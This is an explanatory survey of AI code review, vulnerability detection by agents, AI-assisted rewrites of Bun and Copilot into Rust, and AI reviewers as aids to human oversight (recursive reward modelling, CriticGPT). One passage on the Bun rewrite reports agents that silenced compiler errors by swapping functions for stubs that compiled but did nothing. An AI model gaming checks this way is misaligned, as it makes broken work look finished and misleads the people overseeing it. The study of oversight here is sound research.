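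The gain of 4.9 points suggests that different models miss many of the same critical bugs. If two reviewers each caught 61.3% of these bugs and their misses were independent, together they would catch 85% (1 − 0.387²). But the budget was fixed, so adding a second model would have left less for the first, which may also have limited the gain. The low overlap between models in AACR-Bench may be partly due to its many minor points about readability, on which reviewers can easily differ.

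Recall above 60% can't safely be compared with the 18% to 51% that models without added context achieved in AACR-Bench, because critical bugs are probably easier to find than ordinary ones. In MCR-Bench, models found 52% of critical defects and 41% of trivial ones. GitHub's headline figures also don't distinguish between bugs visible in the diff and bugs that depend on other files.

LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, has a separate benchmark also called ReviewBench. To find some of the problems in it, an agent has to infer unwritten contracts from the surrounding code. The shop's ledger rule would be an example if nobody had written it down and a reviewer had to infer it from the fact that every other function that changes a balance also adds an entry. LangChain started from real review comments, but many were questions or minor complaints, so it used a model to flag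 the weak ones and then checked the rest by hand.

### Harder, or only rarer?

Defects that depend on other files account for at most 15.5% of the comments in AACR-Bench and, by the more believable count, 12% of the pull requests in SWE-PRBench. They may be more common in real code than in either benchmark, because both answer keys leave out any defects the reviewers missed. AACR-Bench also excludes pull requests that change more than 1,000 lines, which have more chances to conflict with code elsewhere.

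In AACR-Bench, models without added context found defects that depend on other files less often than defects visible in a diff hunk, by an average of nine percentage points. Their detection rates for defects that depend on other files and those that depend on the rest of the same file differed by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. The main difficulty may therefore have been the lack of any code outside the hunk, whichever file it was in. For agents, which can open other files, there was no clear gap.

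Cross-file defects explain little of the low recall in AACR-Bench. Of the problems that models without added context missed, 47% were visible in the diff hunk alone, 36% needed the rest of the file and 17% needed the wider repository. Even if the models had found every problem in the last group, their average recall would have risen only from 36% to 47%.

These comparisons also don't separate a defect's location from its type. A misspelt name is visible in the hunk and easy to spot, while a broken rule about account balances would be hard to find even if all the relevant code were in one file. A cleaner experiment would plant the same defect in two versions of a program, one with `refund_amount` and `add_credit` in the same file and one with them in different files. If reviewers caught the confusion between cents and dollars less often in the second version, the file boundary would be the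 cause. Planting the defects would also provide a complete list of them, including those no reviewer finds.

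## Can security flaws be judged one function at a time?

Security flaws usually can't be judged one function at a time, since many arise only from how other code uses a function. When researchers checked three standard datasets, they confirmed 151 functions as vulnerable and found that none could be identified with certainty from its own code. In 2026, agents that search whole projects have found large numbers of real flaws, including at least one found by comparing calls in different files. Reviewers confirmed about 90% of one large batch of reports, but nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed.

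### The same function, safe and unsafe

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, for example to crash a program or read private data. Suppose an online shop prints address labels with room for 20 characters:

```
copy_name(label, name):
    copy every character of name into label

print_label(name):
    if name has at most 20 characters:
        copy_name(label, name)

print_gift_label(name):
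    copy_name(label, name)
```

In languages such as C, which don't check lengths automatically, copying a 30-character name into a 20-character space overwrites whatever the program keeps next to that space in memory. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. `print_label` prevents it by checking the length first, but `print_gift_label` doesn't.

Adding `print_gift_label` made a safe program unsafe without changing `copy_name`. A model shown only `copy_name` has to give the same answer before and after the addition, so one of those answers must be wrong, however capable the model is.

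The code of `copy_name` does show its precondition, that the name fits the label, but someone still has to check every caller against it.

### Datasets that ask about single functions

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on finding vulnerabilities with machine learning. In 88% of them, the task was to decide whether a single function was vulnerable.

The researchers then examined three popular datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul, which consist mainly of C code. All three label a function as vulnerable if a security fix later changed it. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours checking 100 of these functions from each dataset against the original fixes.

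| Dataset | Really vulnerable, out of 100 | Identifiable from the function alone | Best published F1 | F1 from word counts | F1 from always answering "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 39 | 0 | 96% | 86% | 9% |
| Devign | 47 | 0 | 68% | 62% | 65% |
| DiverseVul | 65 | 0 | 48% | 11% | 10% |

About half of the labels were wrong, often because a security fix also changes functions that had no flaw. If a programmer adds a length limit to the inputs of `copy_name`, for example, every function that calls it needs editing too.

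Most of the 151 real vulnerabilities depended on what another function did or on the values that callers passed in. One function from TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library, divides by the number of pieces requested and crashes if that number is zero. This is a vulnerability only if some caller can pass zero. Conversely, for 82 of 90 functions labelled safe, Risse and colleagues could invent a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable.

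This is a strict standard, and a reviewer can be useful without meeting it. "This crashes if the number of pieces is zero" is correct and worth reporting whatever the callers do. But scoring on these datasets is based on a plain yes or no answer, which the function's code alone can't justify.

To find out why earlier systems scored so well, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word appeared in a function. It came within about ten points of the best published system on BigVul. Word counts don't capture the logic of the code, so the classifier must have relied on accidental patterns in the data. If many of the vulnerable functions came from one project, for instance, that project's variable names would help to identify them.

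The results for the other two datasets are less striking than they look, because always answering "vulnerable" would score higher than the word counts on Devign and nearly as high on DiverseVul. The last column of the table gives these scores, calculated from the share of functions labelled vulnerable in each dataset. The best system on DiverseVul must have used something other than word counts, though that could also be an accidental pattern.

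### Giving the model related functions

If the missing information is in other functions, supplying them should help. In early tests it made little difference.

*Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) introduced JitVul, a set of 879 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, each with the function as it was before and after the fix. A model gets a pair right if it labels the first version vulnerable and the second safe. This is still function-level evaluation because the model judges one function, though in some set-ups it can see others. The researchers tested models with the function alone, with up to five related functions chosen by similarity, and as agents that could look up any function's code, the functions that call it and the functions it calls.

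Two studies made similar comparisons without agents. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added callers, callees and shared variables to the input of small models trained on code. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) added either callers or callees to the input of four commercial models.

| Test | Model | What the score counts | Function alone | Related functions added | Agent | Score possible without reading the code |
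|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JitVul | GPT-4o, basic prompt | Pairs labelled correctly | 1.0% | 1.0% | 17.6% | 25% |
| JitVul | GPT-4o, told to work step by step | Pairs labelled correctly | 15.0% | 18.7% | 19.1% | 25% |
| Li and colleagues | UniXcoder | Functions labelled correctly | 56.7% | 54.2% | Not tested | 50% |
| Lira and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini | Vulnerable functions recognised | 89.6% | 84.2% | Not tested | 100% |
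| Lira and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Vulnerable functions recognised | 99.2% | 97.9% | Not tested | 100% |

The last column shows why these scores are hard to interpret. Tossing a coin for each function would get 25% of JitVul's pairs right, more than any system did in the main results. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 66.0%, slightly below the 66.7% it would get by calling every function vulnerable.

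Yildiz and colleagues conclude that agents are better at telling the vulnerable version from the fixed one, but the rise from 1.0% to 17.6% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A model that gives both versions the same label gets no pairs right, so even random variation in its answers would raise its score. Random variation would also produce more pairs with both labels wrong, and the researchers found that such pairs typically became more common as scores improved.

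Lira and colleagues tested only vulnerable functions, so a model could score 100% by always reporting a flaw. GPT-4.1 Mini's score fell from 73.8% to 54.0% when the callees were added to its input. The extra code may have made flaws harder to detect, or it may have made the model less likely to report a flaw in any code. The test also could not measure false alarms, and *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found high rates of them when eight models judged source code at function level.

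Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified and explained 93.6% of a sample of these vulnerabilities from the function alone. This doesn't contradict Risse and colleagues, because a model can correctly point to where a length check is missing without being able to tell whether a caller has already made that check.

Related functions can also contain too much irrelevant code. In tests by Li and colleagues, the function and everything added to it had to fit into 1,024 tokens. Accuracy rose only when they both selected the most relevant code and trained a model to reason about it, reaching 67.8% on the same dataset.

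That dataset includes only fixes that changed a single function, yet some of its flaws can't be understood from that function alone. In the database program MariaDB, a function that reported whether a value was constant always returned true. The code that plans database queries relied on this result and could crash when it was wrong, but nothing in the function itself looks dangerous.

### Giving the model the right functions

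*ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) gives a clearer picture because it separates finding the relevant code from understanding it. It traced 1,000 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects back to their causes. The fixes changed more than one function in 40.8% of cases, but the flaws involved more than one in 70.3%.

For example, in a program that downloads newsgroup messages, a function calls a helper in another file to allocate memory. If the requested size is zero, the helper returns nothing, and the program crashes because the function uses the result without checking it. The function has 67 direct callers and callees, but only the helper matters here, so including all of them would mostly add noise.

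The remaining 29.7% of flaws involved only one function, which seems to conflict with Risse and colleagues' result of none, but the two studies used different standards. Sun and colleagues asked which code explains a known flaw, while Risse and colleagues asked whether someone reading only the function could be sure the flaw exists.

Sun and colleagues then compared two inputs: the code that the fix changed, and all the code that explained the flaw. When the second input contained more code than the first, it raised the four models' F1 scores by 7.5 to 13.0 percentage points. A report counted as correct only if it described the right cause, which excluded lucky guesses.

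Three of the four set-ups still did worse on flaws that needed additional functions than on those where the changed code was enough. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, did about equally well on both once it had the right code.

In practice, reviewers have to find the relevant code themselves, whereas the researchers identified it by working backwards from the fix and the public record of each flaw. But agents that had to search the repository did almost as well as agents that could see only the relevant code. In a sample of 100 flaws, the agents had looked at 95.6% of the key lines when they found the flaw and 87.2% when they missed it. Most misses therefore seem to come from misjudging code the agent had already read.

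These scores are approximate because a language model decided whether each report matched the known flaw. It agreed with human judges on 66% to 78% of reports, depending on which model had written them. The disagreements didn't change the models' ranking, but small differences between scores may not be real.

A yes-or-no label also gives a programmer little to check. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes VulnGym, a newer test in which an agent must explore the repository and show a verifiable path by which the program reaches the flaw.

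### Flaws found by searching whole projects

Benchmarks of known flaws can't show whether agents find new ones. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. The agent had each project's files and standard tools, but no special instructions on how to use the tools.

One flaw was in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files. The agent first tried fuzzing (running the program on huge numbers of random inputs) and then reading the code, but neither worked. Next, it read the project's history and found an old security fix that had added a missing size check, so it looked for other places that called the same function. According to Cyber Security News, a call in another file still lacked the check.

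This is the `print_gift_label` problem in a real program. Both callers used the same function, and only comparing them revealed the flaw.

Other discoveries required less searching. In OpenSC, which handles smart cards, a few lines joined pieces of text without checking that the result would fit. The image library CGIF relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original. This is almost always true, and the agent had to understand the compression method to see when it isn't.

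Later searches have found other types of defect. In *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*, Ticong (2026) reports that the issues came from 25 projects and included protections that had been silently disabled. The code that provides a protection can be correct even when the program runs without it.

Many of these flaws had survived years of testing. *SWE-Test* (2026) cites a 16-year-old vulnerability in the media library FFmpeg, in a line of code that fuzzers had run more than five million times. An AI agent found it in early 2026.

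The 500 flaws aren't a representative sample of security problems, because Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, which a crash can confirm. The shop's `import_balances` function breaks the rule that balances must match the ledger, but it doesn't crash. The Ghostscript result is good evidence that an agent can compare calls across files, but much weaker evidence that it can discover an unwritten rule.

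### How many of the reports are real?

The largest set of checked reports comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, as of May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

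The model was therefore usually right that a flaw existed but often overrated its severity. The 90.6% measures precision only for reports that the model considered serious, so we can't assume that the other 16,817 are equally reliable.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a later service launched in October, leaves more of the checking to maintainers, and its reports have fared much worse with one project. Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 34 reports that are now public, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Its maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess. Even if they accept all nine, the confirmation rate will be only 44%.

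One project can't establish a general rate, and some of the rejected reports may describe real bugs that aren't security problems. But the difference between 90.6% and 44% shows how much precision can depend on which reports people count and who judges them.

VulnCheck also points out that by November Anthropic's public list had grown to 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. The low number of fixes reflects the work of checking and repairing flaws more than whether the flaws are real. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said that people had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the list leaves out flaws that partner companies find and fix in their own software.

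VulnCheck makes a stronger point when it asks how the 419 withdrawn findings are reflected in the claimed precision, now 94.2%. The roughly 1,650 duplicates are less of a problem, since a flaw that someone else has also reported is probably real. Outsiders can't answer VulnCheck's question while most of the findings remain private, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticises Anthropic for withholding the details.

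### How many flaws did the agents miss?

None of these figures gives the agents' recall, because recall also depends on how many flaws nobody has found. A search that finds 1,000 real flaws has a recall of 80% if the code contains 1,250 and 1% if it contains 100,000. Its precision could be 90% in either case.

A later search can show that an earlier one was incomplete. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla then found and fixed 271 more while testing Mythos Preview on a version released soon afterwards. If all 271 were already present during the first search, Opus 4.6's recall was at most 7.5% (22 out of 293). This limit is rough, because some of the 271 may have been in newer code and the second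 search may have been more thorough. The same calculation can't be done for Mythos Preview, because the number of vulnerabilities it missed is still unknown.

Benchmarks avoid the problem by counting only known flaws. Anthropic reports that the best scores on one of them, CyberGym, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But lists of known flaws, like the answer keys for code review, are incomplete, and *SWE-Test* describes recall measured against them as biased.

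## Which checks catch faults that no single file shows?

Type checkers, tests, formal proofs and AI reviewers can all catch faults that span several files, but most of them work only if someone has written down the rule that the fault breaks. Comparing a program with an older version can reveal breaks in many unwritten rules, but new software has no older version to check against. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, had one when AI agents rewrote about 535,000 lines of its code in 11 days. The rewrite passed every existing test, but 19 new faults turned up afterwards.

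### Two faults in the online shop

In the shop from earlier sections, `refund_amount` returns cents and `add_credit` expects dollars, so a $5 refund becomes $500 of credit. `import_balances` sets customers' balances without adding ledger entries, so balances no longer match the ledger. All three functions pass their own unit tests.

| Check | Refund in cents, credit in dollars | Import without ledger entries |
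|---|---|---|
| Type checking with plain numbers | Misses it | Misses it |
| Type checking designed around the rule | Finds it, if cents and dollars are separate types | Finds it, if only the ledger code can change a balance |
| Interface test | Finds it, if both sides use the same example | Misses it |
| Integration test of the feature | Finds it | Misses it, unless the test also reads the ledger |
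| Property-based test of the ledger rule | Misses it | Finds it, if the test includes imports |
| Comparison with an older version | Finds it, if the older version gave refunds as credit correctly | Finds it, if the older version imported customers correctly |
| Formal proof | Finds it, if the requirements give the right amount | Finds it, if the requirements include the ledger rule |
| AI reviewer with the whole repository | Can find it by reading both functions or running the code | Can find it by working out the ledger rule |

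A compiler checks types across every file, but it can't catch a mix-up between cents and dollars if both are plain numbers. If a programmer defines separate `Cents` and `Dollars` types, the compiler rejects code that passes one where the other is expected. Many languages also let a programmer restrict which code can change a value. If code can change a balance only through a function that also writes the ledger entry, an import that skips the entry won't compile. Both checks also apply to code that an agent adds a year later. They won't stop someone from labelling 500 cents as `Dollars(500)`, or a script from writing straight to the database.

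An interface test checks both sides of a call against one shared example, such as "the refund on a $5 mug is 5". The shared example replaces the different values the two unit tests expected, 500 and 5, so `refund_amount` now fails. Interface tests only work where one piece of code calls another, so they can't check `import_balances` against the ledger code, which it never calls.

An integration test that returns a $5 mug for store credit and checks that the balance rises by $5 would find the refund fault. The obvious test for the import brings in a customer with $40 and checks that the balance is $40, so it passes despite the fault. To expose it, the test would also have to recalculate the balance from the ledger, and a programmer who thought of that would probably have noticed the missing entries already.

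In a property-based test, a programmer states a rule and a tool generates the cases. The tool could run random sequences of purchases, refunds and imports, and compare every balance with its ledger entries after each step. If it chose among ten operations at random, a sequence of 20 would include at least one import 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), so a few sequences would almost certainly find the fault. The same test would miss the refund fault, because `add_credit` adds the wrong $500 to both the balance and the ledger. The programmer would need a second rule to find it, for example that the credit for a return never exceeds the price paid.

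The tool also tries only the operations on its list, so a programmer who adds `import_balances` has to remember to list it too. A nightly job that compares all the shop's balances with the ledger doesn't need a list. It would also catch the clash between two copies of `add_credit` running at the same time, which a test that runs one operation at a time can't. But it finds faults only after they have affected real accounts.

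A formal proof covers every possible input. If one requirement is that a refund of d dollars raises the balance by d, the proof checker will reject code that raises it by 100 × d. It will also reject `import_balances` if the requirements include the ledger rule. A weaker requirement, such as "a refund increases the balance", would not catch the refund fault.

An AI reviewer can sometimes catch these faults without being told the rule. For the refund, it can open both functions and compare the units, or run the new line on a test order and see $500. The import is harder because no call connects it to the ledger code, so the reviewer has to infer the rule from the other functions that change balances. It may fail to, so a review that finds no fault is weaker evidence than a passed property-based test of the same rule.

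### Comparing old and new outputs

When programmers rewrite existing software, they can run both versions on the same input and investigate any difference in output. If the old shop software correctly gave $5 of credit and the new version gives $500, the comparison exposes the fault even if nobody wrote down which units the functions use.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used this method to move about 25,000 lines of a JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The developer gave Claude Code and Codex hundreds of small prompts over two weeks, and required the two versions of the engine to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The versions' intermediate results also matched, including the tree that represents a program's structure. The developer reports no regressions. The method suited this project because the engine should always turn the same program into the same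 output, and JavaScript has a thorough public test suite.

Two versions of a program in different languages can produce different outputs without either being wrong. *RustAssure* (2025) gives the example of a function that returns a memory address, which changes from one language's environment to another. Ordinary tests also leave much of a large program unrun. *RustAssure* proposes running both versions on symbols instead of particular values. For a refund of d dollars, one version might return d and the other 100 × d, which shows the difference for every amount at once.

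None of these comparisons can find a fault that both versions share. If the old shop's import also skipped the ledger, a faithful rewrite would skip it too, and the outputs would match.

### OpenAI's reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained and used the AI reviewer that it runs on every internal pull request. People rated the comments that several versions of the reviewer made on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff and a default prompt, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also access the repository and run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

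The models Kumar tested in *SWE-PRBench* scored lower with extra context, but unlike OpenAI's, they couldn't search for it themselves. OpenAI added repository access and code execution together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The results also don't separate faults visible in the diff from those that depend on other files.

Trębacz and colleagues accepted slightly lower recall in exchange for higher precision, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want the reviewer to make the comments that maximise

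P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

where P is a probability and C is a cost. Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm costs another 5 in lost patience. If catching a serious bug saves two hours, a comment about one is worth making when it has more than a 12% chance of being right. If fixing a confusing name saves 12 minutes, the comment needs to be at least 88% likely to be right.

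By this formula, a reviewer should often report a suspected violation of the ledger rule even if the suspicion is probably wrong. An instruction to report only problems the reviewer is sure of would suppress that comment. However, false alarms can do more harm as they accumulate, because a developer who has just read ten may ignore the next comment even if it is important. OpenAI's approach lets developers adjust this balance with instructions for all or part of a repository, so the shop could ask for doubtful comments on its payments code and only confident ones elsewhere.

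The priorities reverse when OpenAI uses automated checks to train models that write code. No developer has to read those results, so the checks can be set to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that causes more false alarms. They can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer in daily use often has to infer what the developer intended.

### Results in daily use

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. That rate doesn't measure precision, because authors can act on unimportant comments and ignore important ones. More than 80% of reactions to comments were positive, but the people who react may not be typical of those who read the comments. Trębacz and colleagues also say that fewer merged changes needed later fixes,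 but they give no figures.

The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led to changes, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer is about as effective on AI-written code as on human-written code. But the writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model, and a fault that both overlook would produce no comment, so it wouldn't affect either percentage.

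In a second experiment, the researchers took problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then varied how much computation a new reviewer could use. The new reviewer found many of the serious problems using a small fraction of the tokens that had gone into writing the code. With less computation, though, its recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. Limiting computation may therefore do more harm when a team reviews a large AI-written codebase. The experiment can't measure how many problems the earlier reviewer missed.

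Reports on deployed reviewers in 2026 give more detail about use than about results. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes a reviewer that reads linked issues and pull requests, which helps it spot code that seems fine alone but isn't what the project asked for. The number of reviews shows wide use, but not how many faults the reviewer caught or missed. GitHub also found that better tools for exploring code at first made Copilot's reviews worse. It then reorganised the agent's work around the evidence in the pull request, which made reviews cheaper. Evidently, access to a repository doesn't help much if the agent explores it without a clear purpose.

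### How Bun's developers checked a million new lines

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers first wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and they repeatedly had to fix crashes and memory leaks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Sumner, explains that Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these faults. In most of the code, the compiler now enforces memory rules that people used to have to enforce in every review.

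Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the whole project cost about $165,000. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Other agents then worked out how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448, staying as close to the original structure as possible.

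**The compiler** found many of the problems between parts of the program. Sumner wanted about 100 separately compiled parts where the Zig version had one, and these parts couldn't have circular dependencies. Removing the circular dependencies revealed roughly 16,000 compiler errors. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing functions with stubs that compiled but did nothing. Sumner changed the instructions and had the reviewing agents reject any workaround that needed a long explanation.

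**AI reviewers** checked every change before an agent committed it. Two copies of Claude looked for reasons the code was wrong, without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. In one case, the new code told the libuv library to close a connection, then immediately released the connection's memory. But libuv finishes closing connections slightly later, so it would have used the released memory and then released it again. The code compiled, but the reviewer found the fault from the diff alone, because libuv is a public library whose behaviour the model had probably learned in training. If the code had called one of a company's own functions instead, the reviewer would have needed to open the file that defines it.

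**The existing tests** checked the finished program. They were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the rewrite only when every test passed on all six platforms, after confirming that none had been skipped or deleted.

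Sumner himself focused on checking the process. He read the guides, watched the agents' output, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the two versions. He also compared much of the Rust with the original Zig, though the change added over a million lines. When he found a recurring mistake, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

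### Faults that appeared after the merge

Sumner counted 19 regressions by early July, eight weeks after the merge, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. He explains four:

- One line both checked a result and added a file to a list. Rust skips this kind of check in the version that users run, so it never added the file, and live updating of some web pages broke.
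- Text in the UTF-16 format uses bytes in pairs. The Zig version ignored a leftover byte at the end, while the Rust version crashed.
- An agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.
- Bun replaces markers such as `<r>` with colour codes. The Rust version did this after inserting package names instead of before, so a package called "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr".

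Comparing old and new outputs would have exposed all four faults, but only with the right inputs. Few testers would think to try a project with more than 270,272 long filenames. A careful reader could have found the temporary value without running the code, because a comment beside it said it was a stand-in.

These examples are better evidence about translation than about integration. The agents kept the structure of the Zig program, so they inherited interfaces that its developers had already made to fit together, along with some of its mistakes. The lower filename limit exposed an old error in the Zig code, which accessed a position just past the end of a list. The next version of Bun fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release, and a strict comparison of outputs would flag many of those fixes as differences.

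Nineteen regressions in about 780,000 lines of Rust is one for every 41,000 lines. That rate is a minimum, because it counts only the faults people had found. Since the merge, the team has run 11 rounds of AI security review. It has also run 100 billion generated inputs through the code that reads file formats, which led to about 15 pull requests with fixes.

Bun's Rust version has been widely used through Claude Code, which adopted it in June. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed program. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed, although Claude Code may not use all of Bun's features.

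Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, is more sceptical. By 27 July, Bun had gone 11 weeks without a numbered release, its longest gap since 2022. Open pull requests from the project's AI account had nearly doubled in 18 days, from 1,277 to 2,475. These may include duplicates, new features and fixes for old bugs, so the count doesn't measure faults in the rewrite. But the increase suggests that agents were proposing changes much faster than the team could review them.

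### GitHub's rewrite in 128 steps

GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The migration took about 14.5 weeks and cost roughly $120,000 in tokens. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Toub, who led the work, says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

GitHub replaced its code in stages, unlike Sumner, who replaced all of Bun's Zig code at once. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team used 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions. A connecting layer let the Rust and JavaScript code work together during the migration.

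Working in stages makes faults easier to trace. If refunds worked in Monday's release and fail in Tuesday's, the cause is probably a change made between them. The new code also has to work with the old code at every stage, so a mismatch between the two can show up early. The disadvantage is that working in stages requires temporary code to join the two languages, which was one of Sumner's reasons for replacing everything at once.

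The steps were still large. If the 128 pull requests contained all the new code, they averaged at least 6,250 lines each, while AACR-Bench excluded any pull request over 1,000 lines. Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all 800,000 lines. We have no count of later faults to compare with Bun's 19, so we can't say whether working in stages let fewer faults through.

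### New software has no earlier version

Anthropic reports that its developers moved ten code packages, some with hundreds of thousands of lines, to new languages in one month. In such projects, developers can answer most questions about what the new program should do by checking the old one. Bun's tests had also built up since 2021, so they covered many problems developers and users had already run into.

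Suppose the shop instead asks an agent to build a loyalty scheme that gives customers 5% of what they spend. The request doesn't say whether spending includes postage, or what happens to the reward when someone returns an item, so the agent has to choose. If it also writes the tests, they will probably check for whatever it chose, and a wrong choice will pass. More tests of the same kind won't help, and a second agent may make the same assumption.

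Once the scheme is running, its first version can serve as the baseline for later changes. Comparing outputs against it will catch many accidental changes, but will also pass any mistakes carried over from the first version and flag their corrections as differences.

For new software, the rules therefore cannot come from old behaviour. An agent can search the code for patterns and propose rules, for example that every change to a balance should have a ledger entry. A person who knows the business can then decide whether the import is a mistake or a deliberate exception. If it is a mistake, programmers can restrict which code may change balances, or add a property-based test and a nightly comparison. Making one decision per rule is far less work than reading every line, but this approach misses any rule that neither the agent nor the person thinks of.

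## Can AI reviewers help people oversee AI-written codebases?

AI reviewers can help people find faults in AI-written code, but they still miss too many to replace human review. In a November 2026 test, three recent Claude models accepted at least 45% of the changes that passed a benchmark's tests but failed stricter ones, though some of the stricter tests may have been unfair. People are also reading a smaller share of the code. At one software company, people went from reviewing 89% of pull requests to 68% as the number of pull requests tripled. Adding a second AI reviewer helps less than people might expect, because models often make the same mistakes.

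### Judging a whole by judging its parts

Developers train many models on human judgments. People rate a model's work, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to produce work that the reward model rates highly. This method fails when the work is too complex for people to judge.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. People first train an assistant on a task simple enough for them to judge. The assistant then helps them judge a harder task, so they can train a more capable assistant, and so on. For example, instead of reading every draft, someone training an AI to write fantasy novels could have assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters, then combine their reports into one verdict. For a codebase, assistants could review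 each file, run the tests and look for security flaws.

Using AI reviewers to help people oversee code relies on evaluation being easier than production, which Leike and colleagues state as an assumption, and on judgments of the parts combining into a sound judgment of the whole. They write that the person has to divide the work exhaustively, because a new agent could do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. One agent could propose a division and another could point out what it omits. They leave open whether small errors in one assistant would lead to larger errors in the next assistant.

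In the online shop, assistants that each reviewed one file could approve both `import_balances` and the ledger code without any of them checking that balances match the ledger. A person could assign that check to another assistant, but only if they knew that balances had to match. Dividing a review by file can therefore miss rules that span files, and assigning an assistant to each rule solves this only if the list of rules is complete.

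### CriticGPT

OpenAI tested one step of this idea in 2024 by training a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, explained each one, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers gave them access to a critic model and asked them to choose bugs that it missed at least once in three tries. The researchers then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the contractors would rank highly.

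The researchers compared CriticGPT with human reviewers on new inserted bugs and on natural ones, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. Raters preferred the model's critique to the human one in more than 80% of comparisons on inserted bugs and in 63% on natural bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did.

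Neither set of bugs shows how well CriticGPT finds errors that people overlook, because the inserted bugs resembled its training data and a contractor had already noticed each of the natural ones. A better test used ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these, a person checked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated such answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating. Part of the difference comes from CriticGPT choosing which answers to recheck, which is also useful.

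Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. However, they didn't catch noticeably more bugs than CriticGPT. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often added their own. They therefore mainly improved its precision, and would probably have missed a bug that CriticGPT missed.

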